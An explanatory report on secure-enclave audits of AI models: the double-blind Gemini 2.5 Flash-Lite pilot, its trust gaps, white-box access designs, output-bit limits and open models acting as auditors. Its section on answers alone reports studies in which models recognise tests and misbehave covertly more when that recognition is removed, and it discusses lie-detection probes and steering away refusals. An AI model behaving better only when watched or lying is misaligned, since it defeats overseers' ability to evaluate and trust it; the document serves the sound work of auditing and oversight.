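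### Two tests of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite

On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind announced what it called the first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class model. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which Google had described as the fastest and cheapest of the Gemini 2.5 family. It fitted on a single GPU, and its stable version was already a year old. Google therefore risked less than it would have with its most capable model, though the weights were still secret.

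The evaluation ran on a rented virtual machine in Google's cloud. Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), which turns a whole virtual machine into an enclave, encrypted the main memory. An NVIDIA H100 with its own protected mode ran the model. The machine used Confidential Space, a Google service that provides a stripped-down operating system, with remote login disabled. Google streamed the weights into the enclave, where Google's server program answered requests from other software on the same machine.

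The first auditor was the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). Its head, Miles Brundage, is the lead author of the framework that defines the four assurance levels. AVERI used questions from a reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. No model had ever processed these questions. Some were requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, cyberattacks and violent crime, and others were meant to elicit hate speech and encouragement of self-harm.

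The suppliers who wrote these questions for MLCommons had worked under strict non-disclosure terms, and MLCommons did not share the questions widely even within the working groups that defined the hazards and the rules for judging answers. AVERI had representatives in those groups, so it helped design the standard it later applied.

AVERI encrypted the questions before the test. Afterwards, AVERI alone decrypted the answers, and its staff graded them. AVERI then gave Google a confidential report with qualitative findings and some small-scale figures, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

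The Singapore AI Safety Institute ran the second test on the same model, using its own private questions to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore. A general benchmark might miss such content, because what counts as inflammatory depends on local law, languages and relations between communities. The participants have published little else about this test. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google could not see the auditors' questions or the model's responses, and the auditors could not see the model's weights.

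Nobody has published a score from either test. The participants published only the method, so a company deciding whether to use Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite can't learn anything about the model's safety from what they published. The *no suppression* assumption was hardly tested, because the results that AVERI reported went to the provider in confidence.

If the protection held, Google still does not know the questions, and the auditors can reuse them on its next model. Reuse also depends on what AVERI wrote in its report, because any example it quoted would reveal a question.

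Brundage said in reply to a question on social media that AVERI took no payment for the work. AVERI's policy is to refuse money from leading AI companies and their executives, but it accepts free API use from several of these companies, including Google DeepMind.

### How the evaluation departed from the design

The paper's 30 authors all come from the five organisations that took part, and half work at Google, but they are frank about several shortcomings. The table compares the general design with the evaluation that used AILuminate.

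| Part of the process | Design | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's hidden code | Calls only permitted functions | Some proprietary code was beyond the check, and AVERI could not inspect it all |
| Operating system | Anyone can rebuild it from public source and get the same measurement | The source is public, but each build uses private signing keys, so outsiders cannot reproduce it |
| Attestation | Each side verifies it independently | Google's services signed and verified it |
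| Scoring | The enclave calculates overall figures and sends them to the auditor | AVERI received the answers and graded them itself |

Google's code was the hardest of these to fix. Engineers would have had to rebuild Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite from functions in open-source libraries for the check to cover it, and the team judged this too large a task for the project. As a result, unreviewed Google code had access to AVERI's questions inside the enclave.

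A sandbox like the one in the Cambridge design, which confines a program regardless of which functions it calls, would have been a natural substitute for the missing check. The paper says only that the server took requests through a Unix domain socket, a channel between programs on one machine. The socket lets the server work without a network connection but does not by itself prevent the server from opening one.

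The change in scoring makes practical sense because deciding whether an answer is harmful often takes human judgement. It posed little risk to Google, since AVERI received only the kind of text any customer could get from the model. But it moved the grading outside the enclave, so AVERI's staff could in principle have misgraded or omitted answers, and no attestation would have revealed it. The *faithful testing* assumption therefore still depended on AVERI.

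### What AVERI still had to trust Google for

Trask and colleagues' approach still requires some trust. They consider an enclave safe as long as the cloud operator and the chip maker do not collude against the user. This assumption is reasonable for, say, a hospital that rents a protected machine from Google, because Google has little reason to want the hospital's records and would need Intel's help to read them.

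In the pilot, Google operated the cloud and was also the company AVERI wanted to hide its questions from. The 2024 trial avoided this overlap because Microsoft owned the computers, and neither the model nor the questions were supposed to be Microsoft's. Because Google had both roles, one of the two companies that would have to collude had a possible motive to do so.

Google's own attestation service verified the attestation, which also weakens the protection because Google might have been able to read the questions without Intel's help. Google could have started an ordinary machine with no memory encryption and had the service certify that machine as a genuine enclave running the approved software. AVERI would then have sent its questions to a machine that Google could read.

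To detect this, AVERI would have had to check the chip's own signature against Intel's certificates. The paper's general description calls for this check and states that no participant has to trust "a central verification service", but in the pilot the participants relied on Google's verification service. The software also included NVIDIA's tool for attesting the GPU, but verifying that the GPU is genuine does not show what the main processor is running.

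Nothing suggests that Google did any of this. It would have required deliberate fraud by people in several parts of the company, for the sake of some questions about an old model. But AVERI still had to judge Google's motives, which an enclave is meant to make unnecessary.

Google's own documentation draws the line in a similar place. Google Cloud's *Confidential Space security overview* describes three attackers that the service is designed to resist:

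- the operator who runs the machine for a customer
- an outsider who sends false measurements to the attestation service
- an owner of some of the data who feeds in misleading inputs to learn about the rest

Attacks on Google Cloud itself are outside the document's scope. Google Cloud supplies the startup firmware, the *hypervisor* (the software that divides a physical computer into virtual machines), the attestation service, and a virtual security chip that records measurements as the machine starts.

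A Google DeepMind employee who set up the machine would count as its operator, so the design protects AVERI against that employee. It protects AVERI much less against someone who controls Google Cloud's infrastructure. Google Cloud says that it limits and audits its staff's administrative access, and that memory encryption makes direct inspection ineffective. AVERI had to take the first claim on trust, relying on one part of Google to keep secrets from another and on the company's management not to order otherwise. Google also physically possessed the machines.

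AVERI also had to rely on Google's build of the operating system. Google publishes the measurements that a genuine copy should have, and outsiders have validated the build process. AVERI could therefore check that the system was an official Google version, but could not rebuild it to confirm that it contained only the published source. If Google had added other code to an official build, the measurement would still have matched the published value.

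AVERI also had no independent way to confirm that the weights in the enclave were the ones Google's customers use, and the paper describes no comparison between the two. Because the model was on public sale, AVERI could have sent harmless questions to both versions and compared the answers, although this would not have detected a filter that reacted only to dangerous questions.

### The authors' defence

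Trask and colleagues told AVERI about the code that could not be inspected, and AVERI accepted the arrangement. They do not say whether the Singapore institute also accepted it. Because AVERI gave informed consent, it has little ground for complaint. But anyone else who relies on the evaluation gave no such consent, and has to trust AVERI's judgement that the remaining risks were acceptable.

Their more general defence of the chip's closed firmware is that every user of the hardware gets the same firmware, so a cloud operator cannot give one victim a special version. This argument works well for Intel's firmware but does not extend to the model's inference code, which Google wrote and supplied for this evaluation.

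They also compare the method with contracts and no-logging promises, which cannot rule out an accidental leak. The enclave is clearly better than the API at preventing such leaks. An ordinary log or backup of the host machine would capture only encrypted data, so nobody at Google could come across the questions through routine work. Apart from an undetected fault in the code, the remaining weaknesses would mostly require someone to exploit them on purpose.

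Google's public description of the pilot, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), states without qualification that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". That is a fair summary of the design. In the pilot, Google could not see the prompts by accident or through normal access, but a deliberate attempt would have had to get past checks that Google partly controlled.

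### Planned fixes

The team plans to return to the operating system, the attestation and the inference code in later work, but gives no dates. Google Cloud already offers a partial solution for the attestation by letting some customers verify their machines through Intel Trust Authority, which Intel runs.

Pey, Gazdag and Costa (2025) examined this option in *Confidential Space Security Assessment* for NCC Group, a security firm that Google had hired. In the version they tested, Intel's service checks the chip's report and issues a digital token. Amazon's cloud, which stores the confidential data, gives access only to a machine that presents a valid token. They found no major vulnerabilities, but several minor weaknesses in the operating system and other software. They concluded that the combination removes the need for implicit trust in Google.

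That conclusion goes a little too far, judging by their own list of threats. Intel's service decides whether a machine is genuine by comparing it with reference values that Google signs and provides for download. An insider who could tamper with those values might get altered firmware accepted. The arrangement still helps, because someone who corrupted Intel's service would also need an accomplice at Google. In the pilot, Google ran both the verification service and the cloud.

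The pilot may not have been able to use Intel's service. Google Cloud announced support for it on C3 machines, but the evaluation ran on an A3 machine, which has the GPU that the model needed. Extending the service to A3 machines would be a useful next step, as would publishing reference values that outsiders could reproduce. Google could build the operating system and sign it afterwards, so that anyone could rebuild it and compare everything except the signature. The simplest remedy would be to rent the machine from a different cloud company, though Google would have to send its weights to a competitor's data centre.

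The team's own priority is to support larger models. The most capable models have trillions of weights and need many GPUs, so the next version will have to protect the connections between machines as well as the machines. The paper on the 2024 trial had warned that the timing of messages between GPUs could reveal proprietary details of a model. The 2026 team also wants to let auditors propose computations on a model without seeing its architecture.

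They suggest that enclaves might one day help to test highly capable models for skills such as hacking. If a model altered its own weights or the software around it, the measurement would no longer match and the machine would halt at once. The enclave would need trustworthy software that kept measuring while the model ran and that the model could not disable, because a measurement taken only at launch would not detect such a change.

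Larger machines will not reduce the work of reaching an agreement. The 2026 paper repeats the 2024 trial's finding that legal agreements and code review take more effort than the computing, but does not report how many hours they took. This effort will matter more as audits become compulsory. MINT Research notes that an Illinois law signed in July 2026 will require AI developers with annual revenue above $500 million to commission independent audits from 2028. If each audit needs its own contracts and review of hidden code, few auditors will manage many of them. The team hopes that standard procedures will eventually make checking an enclave as easy as glancing at a browser's lock icon. That icon shows only that a connection is secure, however, and an auditor would still need someone to read the code.

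### The power to switch the enclave off

Whoever starts the enclave can also stop it, which Trask and colleagues describe as the host's only special privilege. In the pilot, Google could have stopped the machine no matter who had rented it, because Google owned the data centre.

The host can prevent a result by shutting down the test, though this exposes no secrets. The pilot's design limited how selectively Google could do this. The answers left the enclave encrypted, so Google could not have read them and then stopped the test because the model was doing badly.

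The uninspected code weakens this protection too. A host can see when a machine crashes, how long it takes to respond and how much encrypted data it sends. Code with access to both the questions and the answers could be written to slow down or crash after a harmful answer, and the host could then infer that the test was going badly. The list of permitted functions would not fully prevent this either, because code can also vary its running time with ordinary arithmetic.

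AVERI would have known about any interrupted run and could have asked Google to repeat it. But Google took part voluntarily, and no hardware can force a provider to restart the machine. Outsiders would learn of the interruption only if AVERI was free to report it and chose to do so.

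## Examining a model's internals without receiving its weights

In Google's double-blind evaluation, AVERI received only the model's answers, as any customer would. An auditor has *black-box access* when it can query a model and read its answers but can't see the computation in between. Brundage and colleagues consider this typical of outside evaluations. Some auditors get less access. METR's investigators of the Hugging Face break-in could not query the main model involved, according to Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*

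*White-box access* lets an auditor examine and change a model's internal computation. A language model processes text through a stack of layers. For each token, every layer produces a long list of numbers, called *activations*, and passes it to the next layer. The last layer's list determines how probable each possible next token is. The auditor can read the activations or use *steering*, which means altering them while the model runs. The auditor can also calculate *gradients*, which measure how much the output would change if a number inside the model changed slightly.

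According to Trask and colleagues, evaluators who can examine a leading model's internals tend to have deep ties to its owner, often as employees. Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, has designed a way for outsiders to do this without receiving the weights.

### What answers alone can miss

A model may recognise a test and behave better during it. An auditor who can read the model's written reasoning can count how often that reasoning mentions the test. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with AVERI, argues that such counts are too low. Anthropic found unspoken signs of test recognition in the activations of its model Mythos Preview at a rate of 6.5 per cent, while the written reasoning mentioned a test at a rate of 0.8 per cent.

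The higher figure depends on Anthropic's method of interpreting activations, and nobody knows the true rate. More convincing evidence comes from experiments that change whether the model treats a situation as a test. Apollo Research and OpenAI edited the reasoning of o3. Removing passages about being tested raised the rate of covert misbehaviour from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent, and inserting such passages lowered it from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent. Anthropic used steering in two of its models to suppress activations associated with recognising a test, and some kinds of misbehaviour became more common. An auditor with ordinary black-box access could not have run any of these experiments.

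Activations might also reveal knowledge that a developer tried to remove. If a model's answers about a nerve agent show no knowledge of it, an auditor can't tell from those answers alone whether the knowledge is gone or only suppressed.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, divide access into three levels.

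| Access | What the auditor can do | What it adds | Main danger to the provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Question the model, sometimes without its safeguards, and perhaps read its reasoning | Finds dangerous abilities and weak safeguards before release | Misuse of a version without safeguards |
| Grey-box | See token probabilities and some activations, and train the model further on chosen data | Gives more precise estimates and draws out hidden behaviour | The probabilities can reveal the model's size and architecture |
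| White-box | Read and change all activations, and use gradients | Allows searches for internal signs of lying and attacks from inside the model | The auditor may be able to reconstruct some of the weights, or even all of them |

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks providers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but does not define "appropriate". Charnock and colleagues suggest that black-box access might be enough for a minor update, while white-box access might suit a model whose abilities have increased sharply.

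### How much access an audit needs

Goyal and colleagues tested whether deeper access improves an audit. They trained small neural networks, called *probes*, to do the auditor's work, and varied each probe's inputs, number of examples and size.

One task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. Access to internals reduced the error by 0.01 to 0.03, while more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 for all but the smallest probes. Because the gap is calculated from the model's predictions, an auditor mainly needs more of them.

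In another task, a dishonest developer sometimes returned the model's response to a different input. Probes did no better than guessing when given only the final prediction, however many examples they had, but did better the more of the internals they were given. Both tasks used tiny models with five inputs, so the results may not carry over to large models. An enclave would prevent this substitution more directly, because software that both sides have checked would pass the auditor's question to the model and return its real response.

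The task most relevant to language models was detecting lies, which the researchers tested on four open models with 24 to 72 billion weights. They scored each probe by how often it ranked a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest reply, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With 3,000 examples but no activations, the probes averaged 0.90. With activations from one layer, they reached 0.92 from 100 examples and 0.98 from 3,000. Nearly all the benefit came from the layer closest to the output, and each further layer added 0.01 or less on average. A provider might therefore be able to reveal one layer and keep the rest hidden.

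However, the probes were trained on models instructed to deceive. On other kinds of lie, such as denying knowledge to a user with harmful intentions, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, even with full access and the most training data. On one kind, the probes for two of the models did no better than guessing. An auditor who relied on such a probe could wrongly declare a model honest if it lied in a way that the probe's training did not cover.

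Goyal and colleagues also cite an exercise in which a team with a model's weights and training data found the model's hidden objective, while a team with only API access did not. This result supports giving auditors deeper access, although the training data may have helped as much as the weights.

### How activations can give away weights

Simple algebra shows why providers worry about activations. Many steps in a model multiply a list of activations, x, by a table of weights, W, to produce a new list, y:

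y = Wx

Suppose x and y each contain 8,192 numbers, an illustrative width for a large model. W then contains 8,192 × 8,192, or about 67 million, weights. Each matching pair of x and y gives 8,192 equations, so an auditor with 8,192 sufficiently different pairs could solve for all of W, apart from rounding errors.

Steering would make it easier to recover W. If an auditor could set one number in x to 1 and the others to 0, y would be one column of W. Gradients can reveal just as much, because the rate at which the first number in y changes with the third number in x is the weight in row 1, column 3.

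Real models have more complicated operations between these steps, and a careful interface would not show both sides of the same multiplication. But an outsider can still work out a model's width, the length of its last list of activations, by collecting enough token probabilities. The model calculates a score for each possible token from that list, so the scores can vary in only as many independent ways as the list has numbers, however many tokens there are.

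A provider can offer white-box tools without an enclave. Charnock and colleagues suggest either an API that returns internal signals while the weights stay on the provider's servers, or a visit by the auditor to the provider's offices. Both protect the weights reasonably well, but they let the provider watch the tests, and the auditor has to trust the provider about which model produced the activations. An enclave is worth the extra effort only if these problems matter.

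### Pour Demain's design

The design grew out of work by Alejandro Tlaie, then a policy adviser at Pour Demain and a co-author of the paper on access levels. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) examined how outsiders could study a model's internals securely. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes a "de facto glass-box" architecture, which lets the auditor observe the model as it runs but not take a copy of it.

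An enclave holds the provider's weights and the auditor's tests. The auditor's code requests specific signals through what the paper calls an Evaluation Instrumentation Interface, rather than reading the weights directly. Separate controls limit what may leave the enclave.

McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, list the requests that the interface would allow:

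- copy activations from chosen layers
- steer the model by changing its activations
- see which of the model's "experts" handle each token, in models that divide their work among specialised sub-networks
- calculate gradients with respect to the input, which show which parts of a prompt most affected the answer

For example, an auditor could ask a model to plan a cyberattack, then repeat the request with the activations associated with recognising a test suppressed. The interface would make this change and return the new answer, along with any activations the auditor was allowed to see.

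The paper describes three ways of hosting such a facility, each distributing trust differently, so that more providers will agree to take part. A provider would probably prefer to host it in its own data centre, which would leave the auditor in the same position as AVERI in the Gemini pilot. If a public body hosted the machine, the provider would have to send its encrypted weights to someone else's building.

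The architecture is designed to limit, not eliminate, the risk that someone extracts the model. The paper describes the enclave technology as ready for use, but says the interface still has to be built and tested. Much of the remaining risk lies in the interface. An auditor might reconstruct the weights by combining many individually harmless requests, or use steering to switch off the model's refusals and obtain dangerous instructions. Even the size of the weights file can be a trade secret, according to McCann-Sayles and Verma, and the enclave's memory use might reveal it.

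McCann-Sayles and Verma are more optimistic. They write that the provider gets a guarantee that its weights are safe and that auditors know they are testing the correct ones. The first claim holds only if the interface and the exit controls work, and the second still depends on the *deployed model* assumption.

### The test on GLM-5.1

Pour Demain has tested whether interpretability tools can run on a large model in protected hardware. The test used GLM-5.1, an open model with about 744 billion weights, on eight NVIDIA H200 GPUs. The tools came from vllm-lens, an open-source library made by UK AISI. McCann-Sayles and Verma published the results in June 2026. Both work for Tinfoil, which sells the platform Pour Demain used.

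They report that protection added 33 to 38 per cent to the running time with the tools attached, compared with 5 to 7 per cent for ordinary use. Their detailed results give 33.4 per cent for GLM-5.1, and the higher figure appears to come from another model they do not name. The table shows the unnamed model's times, with the percentages for GLM-5.1 where reported.

| How the model ran | Unprotected | Protected | Added by protection | Added for GLM-5.1 |
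|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normally, replaying recorded commands | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% | 6.7% |
| One command at a time, without the tools | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% | – |
| One command at a time, with the tools | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% | 33.4% |

A GPU takes its commands from the computer's main processor and needs hundreds of them to generate one token. To save time, the software that runs the model normally records the whole sequence once, then replays it with a single command. But vllm-lens inserts short pieces of Python code that copy the activations as each layer runs. Replaying the recording skips that code, so vllm-lens has to turn recording off and have the main processor send each command separately.

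Protection slows the traffic between the GPU and the main processor but hardly affects the calculations inside the GPU. The traffic slows because it has to be encrypted and pass through a shared holding area. Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, found that protection made launching one operation take about twice as long on H200s and 3.5 times as long on the newer B300s. This delay matters little with one command per token but adds up with hundreds. The middle row of the table confirms this explanation. Protection added 33.1 per cent without the tools, so the tools' own code accounted for only about five points of the 38.3.

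The total slowdown from examining a model's internals is larger than these percentages. Turning off recording made even the unprotected machine about 3.5 times slower. A protected run with the tools took nearly five times as long as an ordinary unprotected one, and most of that delay would occur without an enclave. This is too slow for a busy public service, but probably acceptable for an audit of a few thousand questions.

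McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest turning recording off only for the layers under examination, an approach nobody had yet tried. If one layer provides most of the useful evidence, as one did for the lie-detection probes, this could save a lot of time.

OpenMined's *Enabling Better AI Audits with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2026), the programme for an event in Brussels in November, gives the 5 to 7 per cent overhead for ordinary use only for a 744-billion-parameter model. In wider benchmarks, Verma and Drean found that the same standard software, vLLM, took between about 30 per cent longer and more than twice as long per token with protection, depending on the workload. For software adapted to protected hardware, the overhead was as low as 1 per cent. Verma and Drean ran most settings only once, so small differences in their results are weak evidence.

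The choice of GPU also affects secrecy. Even in protected mode, H200s send data to each other unencrypted, so if a model is spread over eight of them, someone with physical access might be able to tap the links and read its activations. B300s encrypt these links, so they would suit a secret model better.

Pour Demain also demonstrated the access controls. But GLM-5.1 is an open model, so no provider had to risk secret weights, and McCann-Sayles and Verma report no attempt to steal the weights through the interface.

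### How much may leave the enclave

The provider's risk depends partly on how much information the exit controls let through. A result with n possible values can carry at most log<sub>2</sub>(n) bits, so a yes-or-no answer carries at most one. The table applies this to a test of 500 questions, assuming 200-token answers, a model width of 8,192 and 16 bits per number.

| What the auditor receives | Calculation | Most it can carry, in bits |
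|---|---|---|
| Total score | log<sub>2</sub>(501) | About 9 |
| Pass or fail for each question | 500 × 1 | 500 |
| A probe's lie score for each answer | 500 × 16 | 8,000 |
| One layer's activations for one token | 8,192 × 16 | 131,072 |
| A 256-number summary of one layer for each answer | 500 × 256 × 16 | About 2 million |
| One layer's activations for every token | 500 × 200 × 131,072 | About 13 billion |

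A model the size of GLM-5.1 has about 12 trillion bits of weights, at 16 bits per weight. The amount in the last row is a thousandth of that, but after about 91 million tokens, an auditor who kept copying one layer's activations would have received as many bits as the weights contain.

These are upper limits, and real activations contain a lot of repetition. The limits matter most if the auditor's code is written to steal the weights. It could send out pieces of the weights in place of activations, and a person checking the output would struggle to notice because both are long lists of numbers.

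Even a low limit on output can be unsafe. A typical encryption key has 256 bits, so if the auditor's code could read the key to the provider's uploaded weights, it could hide the whole key in 500 pass/fail results. Anyone with a copy of the encrypted file could then decrypt the entire model. The enclave therefore has to keep the key away from the auditor's code as well as limit the output.

Summaries of the activations offer a compromise. Goyal and colleagues averaged a layer's activations over all the tokens in each answer and compressed the result to 256 numbers, and their probes still detected familiar lies very well. For 500 answers, these summaries contain 6,400 times less data than a copy of every activation. The enclave could also run the probe and release only its scores.

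If a provider strictly limits how much information it releases about a model, the auditor has to know in advance what to look for. A probe can miss a new kind of lie without any sign that it has failed. To find out why it failed, a researcher would want to see detailed activations, form a theory and run more tests, and each round releases more information about the model. The investigations that most need white-box access are therefore often the hardest to fit within the limit.

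Hardware can enforce a limit, but people have to choose it by weighing the harm from a leaked model against the harm from a danger that the auditor misses. Because the provider bears much of the harm from a leak and the public bears much of the harm from a missed danger, the provider has reason to prefer a stricter limit than the public would.

Apollo Research proposes that outside evaluators have the same level of access as the provider's own testers, unless the provider can show that the outside evaluators do not need it. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, recommends shared definitions of the access levels and says that security concerns should not impede safety-critical evaluation. Both proposals would make it harder for a provider to refuse access without giving a reason, but neither specifies how many activations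 to release.

If the provider's staff inspect each output before releasing it to the auditor, they may learn what the auditor is testing, and they can hold back an embarrassing finding by calling it a security risk. Fixed rules for releasing outputs, agreed before the test and built into the measured software, would prevent this and let outsiders see how much evidence the auditor could have received. But the rules would also block any unexpected finding that did not fit the agreed format, and the auditor would then need the provider's consent to change them.

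## An open model as the auditor

When an enclave releases a score or a set of activations, someone outside has to interpret them, and the details that would help that person may also reveal secrets. A language model inside the enclave could interpret the results instead, so that the enclave releases only the verdict. The model would replace a trusted human intermediary, and the enclave would erase everything the model had read.

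*Auditor-in-a-Box* (Rinberg, 2026) proposes such a design with an open model as the judge. Both sides can download and test the model before they rely on it.

### Trusted Capable Model Environments

Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues at Google and Google DeepMind proposed this idea in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible* (2025), calling it a *Trusted Capable Model Environment* (TCME). The parties agree in advance on a model, a prompt, the form of the inputs and the permitted outputs. For Yao's two millionaires, the inputs would be two whole numbers, the prompt would be to identify the larger one, and the only permitted outputs would be "first" and "second".

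A TCME needs three properties. The model must retain nothing between uses. The system must control where information can go, and its users must be able to verify this. The model must also be trustworthy and good enough at the task. According to the paper, existing technology can achieve each of these only partly.

*Secure multi-party computation* addresses the same problem with cryptography. Several parties hold private inputs x<sub>1</sub>, …, x<sub>n</sub> and want to learn y = F(x<sub>1</sub>, …, x<sub>n</sub>) without revealing anything else. They write F as a circuit, a network of simple logical operations, and exchange encrypted values that let them evaluate it. For example, two companies could count the age groups their customers have in common with one AND operation for each age group and a final sum. Security depends on mathematical assumptions, on the parties not colluding, or on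 both.

The overhead grows with the size of the circuit, and many audit questions have no precise F. One example from Shumailov and colleagues is a regulator who wants to know whether a business stores private data in a way that endangers its customers. In their solution, the regulator and the business agree on a prompt, and the model reads the business's code and can output only YES or NO.

One could turn the language model itself into a circuit, but it would run extremely slowly. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) cites a cryptographic system that took about five minutes per token to run a model with 7 billion weights. In the paper's own tests, models of similar size in an enclave answered a whole question in two to three seconds.

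A model is faster and more flexible than a circuit that computes F exactly, but it can be wrong. Shumailov and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small model from 2024, to check solutions to a map-colouring puzzle on a thousand random graphs, and it was right only 35 per cent of the time. It more often wrote correct code for the check, so they suggest combining models with ordinary programs, as Rinberg's design does.

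### A weekly question about training data

Suppose a provider has promised not to train its models on real people's conversations about their health, and an auditor wants to check the new training data every week. A keyword search would also flag medical textbooks and novels. A human reader could tell the difference, but would see the provider's trade secrets and perhaps some of the conversations that the promise protects.

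In Rinberg's design, the two sides first negotiate a *plan*, which specifies the inputs, every step of the computation and the outputs. Some steps are ordinary code, which both sides sign word for word. Others are calls to a named open model, with written rules that the result must satisfy. Neither side can change the plan without the other's signature. A plan for the weekly check might look like this:

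| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Private inputs | The week's training data, from the provider |
| Question | "Is this a real person's conversation about their own health?", with definitions and examples |
| Computation | Code picks passages at random, the model answers the question for each one, and code counts the flagged passages |
| Output | YES if the count exceeds an agreed number, otherwise NO |
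| Public ledger | The signatures, the weekly answer and the outcome of any appeal |

After the usual attestation check, both sides send their encrypted inputs. The software rejects any question outside the signed plan. It then runs the plan's steps, and a final filter, written in ordinary code, releases only one word.

A weekly yes-or-no answer can reveal at most 52 bits a year, so smuggling out a 256-bit encryption key would take nearly five years. The limit holds even if the model malfunctions, because the filter does not depend on the model.

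However, the count has to include everything outsiders can observe. A run that fails without an answer is a third outcome, which raises the maximum to log<sub>2</sub>(3), or about 1.6 bits a week and 82 a year. Even a single bit can reveal something valuable. An auditor who could change the question freely might ask each week whether the provider uses a particular training technique, so the plan has to fix the question as well as the length of the answer.

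### Appealing a false alarm

The answer in week 12 might be YES even though the provider has kept its promise. The answer would not identify the flagged passages, but because the model is open, the provider could run the same check on its own copy of the data and find the likely cause. This might be a set of fictional conversations between patients and doctors that the provider had paid writers to produce.

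Rinberg argues that whenever an alarm is false, some evidence must exist that would show this. The provider gets a fixed period in which to submit it, in one of two forms:

- a small correction to the data, such as fixing a typing error that misled the model, after which the enclave repeats the check
- a second question whose answer would show that the alarm was false

The second form suits this case better because a corrected file would no longer be the one the provider trained on. The provider could ask whether all the flagged passages match scripts listed in its purchase records. Once both sides signed the new question, the enclave would compare the passages with the records and report only whether the appeal succeeded.

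After a successful appeal, a model in the enclave writes a summary of a few words for the public ledger, such as "Passages were commissioned fiction." The ledger also records rejected appeals, which would expose a dishonest provider that kept submitting slightly altered versions until one passed.

The summary weakens the output limit. Five words from a vocabulary of 10,000 can carry about 66 bits, more than a year of weekly answers. If the model had to pick from a fixed list of 16 summaries, each appeal's summary would reveal at most four bits.

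Rinberg believes that this process can resolve "basically any dispute", and that a plan can therefore err on the side of raising alarms. This is too optimistic. The provider's purchase records may be incomplete, and a dishonest provider could forge them. More importantly, appeals correct only false alarms. If the model wrongly answers NO, the provider has no reason to complain, and the auditor does not know anything is wrong.

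### How well the model judges

An open model has advantages over a human go-between. Both sides can try it on examples with known answers, measure how often it is wrong and improve the prompt before they sign. Rinberg's demonstration includes a tool for comparing prompts in this way. The enclave also erases the model's memory after each audit, so the model cannot later reveal what it read.

Its errors would still matter in a check of this size. One of Duddu and He's models, answering eight questions at once, took about 0.26 seconds per question on a single GPU, or roughly 2.3 million questions a week. A large training set contains trillions of tokens, so the plan would probably have to use a random sample.

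If the model wrongly flagged one innocent passage in 100,000, a sample of 2.3 million would produce about 23 false alarms. If a single flagged passage were enough for a YES, the answer would then be YES every week. Requiring 100 flagged passages would solve this, but the answer could then stay NO even if forbidden conversations made up almost one passage in 30,000. Having a second model recheck the flagged passages would help if it did not make the same mistakes as the first.

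*Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) reports a larger practical test of a similar design. A model inside an enclave examines private files and can return only true, false, unsure or error, so forty answers carry at most 80 bits. Another model, outside the enclave, breaks a broad question into small ones and draws a conclusion from the replies. Rowstron tried this on the code of 21 published computer science projects, asking whether each implemented the paper that described it. The system returned yes for 18, and its verdicts on the other three seemed correct on inspection. When Rowstron deliberately supplied the wrong paper, it returned no all 21 times.

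The system was less consistent on matters of opinion. Three other questions concerned only the code: whether it was complete and tested, whether it was production quality, and whether its cryptography was correct. So swapping the papers should not have changed the answers, but 18 of the 63 changed. The system judged one project's code complete, but a coding tool with full access found that the source files were empty skeletons.

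Rowstron sensibly advises people to read the detailed verdict rather than rely on the one-word summary, but a model that explains itself may reveal secrets. Duddu and He ran small open models in a real enclave and asked them questions designed to extract protected details from private documents. Without extra defences, between 49 and 100 per cent of the answers disclosed such details. Special training and a second model that checked and rewrote the answers reduced this to 4 per cent or less. These figures count only the details that their software had recognised as sensitive, so the true rate may be higher. A provider with valuable secrets would therefore have good reason to insist on a one-bit verdict.

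### Inputs written to mislead the model

Openness also helps a dishonest provider, which can download the same model and search privately for text that makes the model give the wrong answer. Shumailov and colleagues had warned that, for this reason, open models might not be the best choice.

Rinberg suggests that the plan list several interchangeable models and that the enclave pick one at random for each run. A provider that could fool only one model in five would pass about one week in five, so repeated cheating would probably trigger an alarm within a few weeks. Each side could also install its own secret detector for manipulated text. The detector could read the data but release almost nothing, and the provider could not practice evading a detector it had never seen.

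A commenter on Rinberg's post proposed using a closed model that only the auditor or regulator trusts. The provider could not practise on it, but could not inspect it either, and the model's maker might have built it to send secret signals. For example, a false alarm might mean that the provider had adopted a certain training technique. The commenter thought this risk might be acceptable because so few bits could escape. It may be acceptable with a friendly regulator, but the provider would be relying on the good faith of whoever built the model. Relying parties would also lose the ability to test the model themselves.

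The same commenter suggested using five models from different companies in different countries and releasing only the majority's verdict. At least three models would then have to collude to send a signal. Voting would also reduce accidental errors. If each model erred independently in 10 per cent of cases, the majority would err in about 0.9 per cent. But language models learn from much of the same text and probably share many errors, so the improvement would be smaller.

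Rowstron relies on deterrence to keep the provider from misleading the model. The provider commits to a hash of every file before the audit begins, and the enclave stops the audit if a file does not match. Any misleading text the model reads therefore becomes part of a record that the provider has signed. But only the provider can decrypt the detailed record, so an auditor who suspected manipulation would need the provider's cooperation or a court order to prove it.

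### Data that never reaches the enclave

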